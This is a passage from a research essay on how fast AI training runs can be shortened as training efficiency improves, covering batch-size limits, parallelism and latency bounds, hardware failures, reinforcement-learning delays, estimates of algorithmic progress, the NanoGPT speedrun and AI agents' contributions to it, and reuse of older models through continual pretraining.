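A company might instead want to reach a particular level of capability as soon as possible, for example the level at which an AI could take over some part of research. This is an older problem. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist should buy a computer for a long calculation if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. (A footnote admits that the paper took two days to write.)

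If the calculation would take W months on today's computers and the scientist waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

**s + W · 2^(−s/18)**

months. This is smallest when the calculation takes 26 months on the new computer, which is again 1/g. A 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if the scientist first takes a year off. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's computers finishes soonest if it starts immediately.

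The same reasoning applies to a training run on fixed chips when efficiency doubles every month. If reaching the target would take 100 days with today's methods, the company should wait 36 days and then train for 44, reaching the target on day 80. If it would take only 30 days, the company should start now. When the goal is to reach a target as early as possible, 44 days is the upper limit for a run, and a company can make its runs much shorter by aiming for smaller improvements.

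All these calculations treat g, the rate at which methods improve, as outside the company's control. In a feedback loop, the length of each run partly determines g. If a schedule produces better researchers, g rises, and the schedule is then too slow.

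## How short a large training run can be made

Two separate limits determine how far a company can shorten a run on a fixed number of chips. One is the total arithmetic, which falls as training efficiency rises. The other is the chain of training steps. In each step, the training program uses the model's errors on a batch of tokens to adjust its parameters slightly. Because the steps have to happen in order, they give a second lower bound:

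**run time ≥ number of steps × minimum time per step**

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million in each step, takes about 940,000 steps. The run lasts 54 days if each step takes five seconds, and 11 days if each takes one second.

These numbers are realistic. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) lists the training schedules of several large models, including about 1.2 million steps for the largest version of Llama 3. That run took 89 days, so each step took roughly six seconds on average, including interruptions.

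Arithmetic still largely determines how long a step takes, so a method that needs half as much arithmetic per token makes each step about half as long. But as steps get shorter, chips spend a larger share of each one moving data and waiting for one another.

### How many steps a run needs

Putting more tokens in each step can reduce the number of steps needed. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. Doubling it improves the estimate, so the model can reach the same performance in about half as many steps. Eventually the estimate is good enough that more tokens add little. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) connected the batch size at which this happens, called the critical batch size, to the amount of noise in the estimates.

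Their model gives a simple trade-off, which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found fits modern language models fairly well:

**tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)**

**steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)**

B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. D_min is the smallest number of tokens needed to reach a given performance, and S_min is the smallest number of steps needed to reach it.

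| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Four times critical | 5 | 1.25 |

Raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by 60% but requires 60% more tokens. A company that is buying chips can run the extra work on the new ones. With a fixed number of chips that are already busy, the extra tokens make the run 60% longer. Larger batches therefore help in a software feedback loop only when the chips would otherwise be idle much of the time.

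*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens, D, roughly as 17.75 × D^0.47. The paper uses a stricter definition of critical batch size, the size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. The formula gives a critical batch size of about 28 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion tokens, but this is a long extrapolation from small models. Bergsma and colleagues got a similar exponent, about 0.5, with a different training method, and found that model size didn't affect the critical batch size.

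The number of steps therefore falls more slowly than the amount of data. If a better method needs only a quarter as many tokens, the critical batch size halves, so the number of steps only halves. If the method instead reduces the arithmetic per token, the number of steps doesn't change.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training copies of partly trained models with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably hurt performance. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens per batch. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

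They used this result to train a model with small batches at first and larger ones later. The model needed 43% fewer steps than the original and performed slightly better. They also found that the older method of estimating the critical batch size from noise gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

It isn't clear how the levelling off fits with the steady growth that Zhang and Bergsma found across runs of different lengths. In practice, developers have gone well past 17 million tokens:

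| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch, in tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 million | at least 94,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 3 million | about 700,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | about 15 trillion | 16 million | about 1.2 million |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | about 230,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 94 million | at least 350,000 |

Kimi K2 trained on about as much data as Llama 3 in a fifth as many steps, using larger batches. Newer training algorithms may be part of the reason, since Kimi K2 and the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) both use versions of Muon. But large batches don't prove that the critical batch size has risen, because the developers may have accepted some wasted data in return for using their chips better. For a run of 33 trillion tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of only about 40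 million tokens.

Newer small-scale results also suggest that the formula's estimates may be too low for some training methods. For 10.4 billion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a different training method at that scale and found almost no loss of performance with batches of up to 2 million.

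A batch-size schedule that saves data won't necessarily save steps. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a model whose batches grew to 7.8 million tokens late in training performed nearly as well as one that used 7.8 million throughout, with a quarter of the data. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) also favours a late switch to large batches, and finds that the large-batch phase should take up a smaller share of the data in longer runs. A late switch suits a company short of computing power, but a company limited by the number of steps would want to switch earlier, because small batches need many more of them.

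### How short each step can be

Thousands of chips can share the work of one step in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes part of the batch, and the groups combine their results before updating the model. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different chips, which pass their results to the chips holding the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer, so the chips must exchange results after every one or two calculations. Some models also contain separate "experts", which different chips can hold.

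Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips.

With more chips, each one gets a smaller piece of the calculation, so its arithmetic takes less time, but the time it needs to move data doesn't fall as fast. Inside a chip, the arithmetic units may have to wait for data from memory. This happens on Nvidia's H100 when it multiplies square matrices with fewer than about 900 rows. Between chips, the network may be too slow to carry all the results. Every calculation and message also has a small minimum delay, however little data it involves.

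If the network can't carry enough data, adding chips still speeds up the run, though less efficiently. Adding chips stops helping once the minimum delays take up the whole step.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a minimum delay of about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A model with 100 blocks does at least 400 of these multiplications in sequence per training step, because each block needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each step therefore takes at least about 3.6 milliseconds.

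At that speed, the 940,000 steps in the earlier example would take less than an hour. But the chips would have to do about 1,400 times as much arithmetic per second as they do with five-second steps. A fixed cluster would need an enormous gain in efficiency to do that, so delays of a few microseconds aren't what keeps today's runs from being shorter.

### How large a run can be in a given time

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries many ways of splitting a training run and finds the smallest cluster that can finish it on time. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, they found that H100s can handle about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months before utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Above roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run is impossible with any number of chips.

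The higher limit follows from the delay per step. If each step takes 3.6 milliseconds, about 2.2 billion steps fit in 90 days. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with around 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

If the company has half as much time, it can do only half as many steps. The model then sees half as much data, so it should also have half as many parameters, and the total arithmetic falls to a quarter. The limit therefore depends on the square of the run's length. The same is approximately true of the lower limit, which comes from moving data:

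| Length of run | Efficient up to (FLOP) | Impossible above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 30 days | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 9 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

Training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. On these assumptions, a company with many more H100s could have trained it efficiently in about 12 days, but not in nine.

In a feedback loop, the company shortens the run by reducing the arithmetic rather than by adding chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts both the arithmetic and the length of the run tenfold. But the efficient limit falls a hundredfold, so the run ends up ten times closer to it.

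The earlier example was a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days. The efficient limit for 72 days is about 26 times as high, so the company could shorten the run about 26-fold, to just under three days, before utilization dropped noticeably. Neither Erdil and Schneider-Joseph nor Davidson makes this rough calculation, which assumes that the efficiency gains shrink the model and its data together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their formulas are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. If the limit is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the shortened run could take as little as seven hours or as much as 28 days.

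The run could still get shorter after that, but each halving would take more than one doubling of efficiency, so Davidson's rule of one extra doubling would underestimate the efficiency gain needed.

### What newer chips and larger batches change

Faster chips don't automatically allow shorter runs. The efficient limit for the H100 is slightly lower than for the older A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated improved versions of the H100:

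| Hardware | Efficient limit for a three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The standard version has fast links only within groups of eight chips. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system extends them to groups of 72, still far short of a whole cluster. In a software feedback loop, the company has to use whatever network it already owns.

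Developers can still change the batch size. The baseline in Epoch AI's simulation assumes batches of around 4 million tokens, growing slowly with the size of the run. When Epoch AI used the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues found, the largest run that could be trained efficiently in three months rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even more optimistic formula from DeepSeek raised it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

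With the growth that Zhang and colleagues found, the 72-day run in the example could shrink about 230-fold, to around eight hours. (The limit falls a little faster than the square of the run's length in this case, because shorter runs use less data and therefore smaller batches.)

Larger runs have less room to shrink. Davidson's future developer trains a model with 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is already about four times the baseline limit for H100s. By the same calculation, that run could shrink about 12-fold with larger batches, to around nine days, just enough to match a tenfold increase in the pace of research. The developer would presumably have newer chips, but those would need faster networks as well as faster arithmetic.

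### Failures, schedules and tests

Real clusters also break down. In many training systems, all the chips have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip stops the entire run. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-chip run that had hardware problems almost every week. The team replaced broken machines with spares and restarted from the most recent saved copy of the model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains one of the most detailed public records of interruptions to a large training run. Meta's run stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Forty-seven of these interruptions were planned, and about 78% of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

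Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and an unexpected failure happened about every three hours. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 200,000, there would be a failure about every 15 minutes. With Meta's recovery times, the cluster could spend about as long recovering as training. But failures might not increase quite this fast with the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run, which had about 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often.

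Companies have also become better at recovering from failures. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 chips. A run that is ten times shorter has about a tenth as many failures, so failures mostly take up a share of the run instead of adding a fixed number of days.

The learning rate controls how much the parameters change in each step. Developers usually raise it at the beginning of a run and lower it towards the end, and the model improves substantially during that final phase. A company that wants to stop a run early therefore has to leave time for this phase or accept a worse model. Kimi K2's learning rate was falling for more than a third of its training tokens.

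*ScheduleFree+* (2026) develops a training method that doesn't need a schedule fixed in advance. The original version worked poorly with large batches, but restoring momentum, a running average of recent changes, let it use batches about as large as the standard method does. Not having a fixed schedule could make it easier to stop training when a model is good enough, but it wouldn't make each step faster.

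Even if a company tests unfinished versions during training, it still has to test the final one, and some tests take as long as PostTrainBench's ten-hour runs.

These later stages make up more of the wait as pretraining gets faster. If the 72-day pretraining run in the earlier example took only three days, the wait for an idea that was ready just before the run started would fall from 102 days to 33, because post-training and testing would still take 30. Making pretraining 24 times as fast would therefore cut the wait only to about a third of its original length.

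### The minimum length of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own chain of steps. In the simplest version, each update of the model waits for every attempt in the batch to finish, so

**run time ≥ number of updates × length of the longest attempt**

100 updates take less than two hours if each attempt takes one minute, but about six weeks if each takes ten hours, as a PostTrainBench task can. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't remove the wait for an attempt to finish.

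An attempt can be slow because the model writes its answer one token at a time. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 33 minutes to write 100,000. Faster inference can shorten this time, but an AI learning to do research may also have to wait for experiments, some of which involve training other models. These waits are hard to avoid if a company wants its AI to become better at long research projects.

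Larger batches can sometimes shorten training, even with the same number of chips. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that generating twice as many attempts can take less than twice as long, because chips can efficiently generate many at once, but the time spent updating the model roughly doubles. The larger batch shortens training only if the time saved outweighs the time spent on any extra attempts the model needs to reach the same performance.

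Companies can also train asynchronously, updating the model whenever enough attempts have finished while longer ones continue. If an attempt takes ten hours and the company updates the model every hour, the version that started the attempt could be ten versions old by the time it finishes. Results from an older version are less useful for improving the current model, and learning from them can make training unstable. The company can reduce this problem by updating less often, but that slows training again.

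Even asynchronous training can't give immediate feedback on long tasks. If an update changes how the model plans a ten-hour project, the company has to wait ten hours to see the full result. It could shorten the wait by rewarding progress along the way, starting attempts from a halfway point or using another model to predict the result. But the model being trained may then learn to score well on partial progress without getting better at finishing projects.

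### Which limits AI researchers could reduce

Very few of these limits are strictly physical, but the delay in sending messages across a large data centre partly is, because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 metres in a microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like current technology could reduce delays at most about tenfold, from 9 microseconds to 0.9, in which time a signal travels about 180 metres.

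Some of the current delay comes from software. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed small calculations on an A100 with Nvidia's standard software, none took less than about 4.5 microseconds. AI researchers could try to write faster code for these calculations, find better ways to split work among chips, and speed up recovery from failures. They could test much of this in minutes or hours, but some problems would appear only on the full cluster.

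Batch size may offer larger gains. No known physical law fixes the critical batch size, and different training algorithms could raise it. Methods that use more information about how the errors change might allow much larger batches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph aren't sure these will ever be practical for the largest models. Companies can at least run early experiments cheaply on small models, since Merrill and colleagues found similar patterns across model sizes.

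AI researchers could also design models with fewer layers, so that each step requires fewer calculations in sequence. Halving the number of layers would raise the three-month limits about fourfold if the model performed as well with the same amount of arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a shallower model would lose.

Bergsma and colleagues found that if a company adds chips in proportion to the batch size, it can finish training sooner by using a smaller model and more data, because this allows larger batches. But if the chips could do all the work on each token at once, a larger model trained on less data would finish sooner. Real clusters fall between these two cases, so automated researchers would have to find the best balance of model size and data for their cluster.

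Long reinforcement learning tasks and final tests are harder to speed up. Better algorithms might help a model learn more from each attempt, but they can't shorten a ten-hour experiment to one hour without changing the experiment. If pretraining falls to a few days, these tasks could easily become the longest part of making a new model.

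## Whether efficiency gains make successive runs shorter

If a company kept training equally good models on the same chips, each run would be shorter than the last, because better methods need less computation. A year from now, a model that takes 90 days to train today might take two days or two months, depending on whose estimate of progress is right. So far, developers have instead kept their runs about the same length and trained better models. Davidson's argument requires that developers be able to halve the length of a run whenever training efficiency doubles.

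### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Companies rarely publish enough about their training runs for outsiders to measure efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from finished models. Some pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the least compute used to reach it falls over time. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date.

Both methods rely on very little data. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth as much compute. If that pair were representative, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

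Epoch's 2024 estimate of 3x a year covers only pretraining, up to 2023. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch and his colleagues estimated 6x with their main method, and 10x and 20x with two others. One of Ho's papers assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower if that assumption is wrong.

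The highest estimate of efficiency gains is 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fits a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and it includes gains from post-training. This measures how quickly developers match what another model can already do. Those developers may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs, which isn't an option for a developer trying to build the strongest model yet.

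Ho's own best guess for all stages of training together is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Length of a 90-day run one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 30 days |
| Epoch's 2025 study, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 15 days |
| Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 9 days |
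| MIRI | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 1.5 to 6 days |

The last column assumes that the developer uses the whole gain to save time and that the chips stay equally busy.

Ho's estimate of efficiency gains of 10x a year implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to believe because the two models don't look that different. Better training data probably explains part of the discrepancy, and the growing size of training runs may explain much of the rest.

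### Gains that appear mainly in large runs

Researchers had previously estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the ones they hadn't tested would multiply that by less than ten, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

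Much of the missing gain appeared with larger models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the total gain came from the switch to Transformers and from a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training data.

None of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier models come from extending the trend to 10²³, which is a large gap. Still, this evidence suggests that the usual estimates count some gains from larger training runs as gains from new ideas. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs got bigger, with no change in algorithms, the usual methods would still record a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

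That example comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by Steven Byrnes, who thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He also says he is nowhere near an expert on the subject. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results from Gundlach's team as efficiency gains of 1.5x a year for small training runs and 2.5x at the frontier.

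Some past progress came from using old ideas in ever larger runs. If the number of chips were fixed, that source of progress would stop unless runs got longer. Researchers could still make progress by finding new ideas that work especially well at large scale.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, is the clearest example of training time falling on fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts unseen web text to a set standard, and the fastest time wins. An early copy of the rules, in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, limits the model to 124 million active parameters and forbids changes to the data, apart from the batch size, but allows almost everything else.

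| Date | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Newer architecture, better learning rate |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new training algorithm |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | More changes to the architecture |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | Extra connections between layers, doubled learning rate |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Many changes |
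| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many changes |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many changes |

The 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In June 2026, Backlist's *@ypwang61* page relayed a social media post that gave a newer record of 77 seconds.

The research organization METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, traced where the first 77 records came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. Together these multiply to roughly the total of 31. The early contestants were mostly catching up with what other researchers already knew, which helps explain why training became 15 times as fast in the first eight months and only about twice as fast in the next 14.

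The speedrun supports Davidson's assumption quite well. By early November 2024, contestants needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion and 7.8 minutes instead of 45, both almost sixfold reductions. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds the same pattern across the whole competition. Nearly all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic, and everything else sped up training only about 1.1-fold.

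It also provides rare evidence on how much work each gain takes. METR (2026) later estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours of work. Surprisingly, the work needed for each 1% hardly rose as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the growth model from Chan and colleagues, this would mean a β near zero, compared with the 1.01 they use. METR doubts that the amount of work would stay so stable over a wider range.

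### The 700-fold fall since 2019

The fall in training time is much larger over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

Only part of this gain comes from needing less arithmetic. The number seems to come from an estimate by Whitfill, which METR gives as 707-fold on fixed hardware. That estimate also counts gains from software that keeps the chips busier and lets them calculate with less precise numbers. According to METR, the arithmetic needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that is 27- to 41-fold, which leaves a factof about 20 from using the chips better.

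A company can't repeat that factor of 20 on a frontier run that already keeps its chips fairly busy, and the factor may never have been that large. Gundlach puts such gains at only about 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2024, with a lot of uncertainty, and estimates that the total cost fell about 75-fold.

Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, gives a similar-looking number, but his includes gains from better and cheaper hardware. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says that training GPT-2 took OpenAI 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips in 2019 and now takes about three hours on eight H100s, at a 600th of the cost. Byrnes roughly guesses that hardware accounts for a factor of six, learning algorithms for five, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for eight. Without the hardware gains, the cost would have fallen about 100-fold.

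### Why gains on small models may not carry over

By November 2024, a speedrun took about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training Grok 3 took nearly 300 million times as much. Many improvements could help at one of these scales but not the other.

Some of the speedrun's improvements probably depend on the exact size of the model. For example, a learning rate tuned for a 124-million-parameter model may be wrong for a bigger one. The speedrun's maintainers agree that some of their methods are unlikely to scale. Their code from mid-October 2024 was about 3.5 times as fast as the standard version at the original size, but when they applied it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training cost 2.5 times less than with the standard version. The two tests used different measures of quality, so this is only suggestive evidence that the gains shrink as models grow.

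Frontier developers have the same problem with their own small experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows how well a pretraining method works in a frontier model.

But some gains carry over. Muon began in the speedrun, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

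### Whether AI agents can speed up training

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. Each of its 19 tasks gives an agent the code for one record, sometimes with a hint about how the next record improved on it. The reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements, even with detailed hints.

Agents have since contributed to new records. By April 2026, the official history credited four of them jointly to a person and an AI system. One system found that the training code had been ignoring one of its settings for months without anyone noticing.

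METR's later study tested how much agents could improve on the 86-second record without human help. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, and let them work for up to five days on 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. When METR re-ran the results to remove lucky measurements, GPT-5.5's changes made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8's about 1.5%. METR estimated that a person could do as much in 16 to 24 hours.

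The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but thought most of them were adjustments to settings and would be less useful for other models. Some were too fragile to accept, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps from a human record of 2,990 to 2,930. It built heavily on ideas that people had published while it was working. When the company required the agents to use only new ideas, they made no progress.

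Anthropic has reported far larger gains than these improvements of 1% or 2%. It regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small language model, and *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a speed-up of about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. The gains differ mostly because the agents started with different code. Code has to be very slow to begin with to become 52 times as fast, and the speedrun's code had already been improved through 78 records. Frontier training code is probably more like the speedrun's, because companies have a strong incentive to remove obvious waste from such expensive runs.

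### Faster parts and faster runs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an AI system that writes and tests programs. According to Google, it sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The second number is so much smaller because the rest of the run takes as long as before. If a routine takes up a share p of the run, and an AI makes it s times as fast, then

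**new run time / old run time = (1 − p) + p/s**

Judging by Google's figures, the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up took about 5% of the run. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, the run would have been only about 5% shorter. Likewise, making 90% of a run 52 times as fast would make the whole run less than nine times as fast, because the other 10% would then take up most of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce spurts in AI progress. AI may first improve the parts of training that are cheap to test, and progress then stalls until it can improve the others. Gains in some parts are also limited, because a routine can't use more than a chip's full capacity. Reducing the number of tokens or parameters that a model needs, by contrast, shortens almost every part of the run at once.

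### What developers have done with the gains

Grok 3 trained for about as long as GPT-4 had almost two years earlier, so essentially none of the efficiency gain in between went into a shorter run. If efficiency improved 3x a year over that period, a company could have trained a new model as good as GPT-4 on GPT-4's cluster in about 12 days by the time Grok 3 came out. xAI instead used 17 times as much arithmetic as GPT-4's training had, with methods perhaps eight times as efficient, for about 140 times the effective training compute.

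This is only weak evidence against Davidson, because runs stay the same length until progress speeds up under both his rule and the formula from Sevilla and colleagues.

Developers should start using efficiency gains to shorten training runs once training takes up a large enough share of each cycle of research and training. Suppose AI does all the research. If training efficiency rises by 1%, the developer can either make the training run 1% shorter or train a better model, which makes the next round of research about 1/N percent shorter. If N is 5, that is about 0.2%, so shortening the run saves more time whenever training takes more than a fifth as long as research.

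In the earlier example of nine months of research and three months of training, training takes a third as long as research, so a company that cared only about the pace of research would already want shorter runs. But companies also have to sell their models, and customers pay for capability, which favors longer runs. Companies would probably switch to shorter runs once a model's main value to them was the research it did, or once models went out of date so quickly that a three-month run lost more from the delay than it gained in capability.

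How close that second point is depends heavily on the estimates in the table. For a company that trains models back to back, the best run length is about seven months if efficiency improves 3x a year, 3.5 months at 10x, and two months at 60x. At the fastest rate, three-month runs would already be too long. But the 60x estimate includes post-training gains, which a company can use without waiting for a new pretraining run.

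OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more again, according to its *AI software progress* page.

### Whether a doubling of efficiency halves the run

The speedrun shows that a run's duration can fall in proportion to the arithmetic it requires, at least on eight chips. On a large cluster, the limits on training steps and data movement eventually prevent this, but a run of today's size could probably become several times shorter first.

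Gains that grow with scale cause a different problem, because using one to shorten a run also makes the run smaller, which reduces the gain. Suppose the figures in the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs show how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained at each scale. A developer who switches to a Transformer and still uses 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP gets a model that would have taken 26 times as much compute before. But a developer who only wants the old level of performance can make the run about ten times shorter, not 26 times, because the Transformer's advantage is only about tenfold with a tenth of the compute.

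By the same calculation, a method like this that doubles efficiency at full scale makes a run about 1.6 times shorter, so halving the run's length would take 1.4 doublings of efficiency. Davidson's rule would then use N + 1.4 instead of N + 1, which would raise the delay in his typical case from 20% to 28%. Few innovations depend on scale as strongly as the Transformer does, so the usual effect should be smaller.

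Better data might also save less time than estimated. Developers increasingly use large models to write or improve training data for other models, and estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to do this. If a company halves a 90-day pretraining run this way but first needs the same chips for a month to produce the data, the cluster is in use for 75 days instead of 45.

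## Reusing an existing model to train its successor faster

A company that starts a new pretraining run usually has an older model that has already learned most of what the new one will have to learn. It can keep training the old model, enlarge it and then train it further, train a new model to imitate its predictions, or use it to prepare the training data. All four can save computation, but most of the evidence comes from small models. Many studies also test only whether a method can match ordinary training, while a feedback loop needs each model to be better than the last.

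### Continuing to train the old model

Continual pretraining means resuming pretraining from an old model's parameters instead of from random numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on one dataset and then collects a second dataset of the same size. Training a new model on both takes twice as much computation as training the old model on just the new data.

Simply resuming the run tends to work badly. By the end of a run, the learning rate is usually close to zero, so the model barely adapts to new data. If developers raise the rate again, training on the new data can overwrite what the model already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

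In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) updated existing models by raising the learning rate, lowering it again, and mixing some of the old data into the new, a technique called replay. Replayed data made up 5% of the second training stage when a model moved from one English dataset to another, and 25% when it moved from English to German. At 405 million parameters, both updated models did about as well on average as models trained from scratch on all the data. A model with 10 billion parameters also matched full retraining on the English update.

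DeepSeek used similar methods in a much larger run, training DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the model became much better at writing code and kept most of its other language abilities. DeepSeek started from a copy saved before the learning rate fell, which avoided the disruption of raising it again. A company that plans to reuse its models could save such a copy in every run.

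It's less clear how many times a company can reuse the same model this way. Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers at the company Zyphra found this problem in GPT-style models trained on several languages, even when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout. It appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the model's size, so the researchers doubt that size alone can prevent it.

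Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured a related effect in more than 450 training runs. Their results fit the formula

**L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E**

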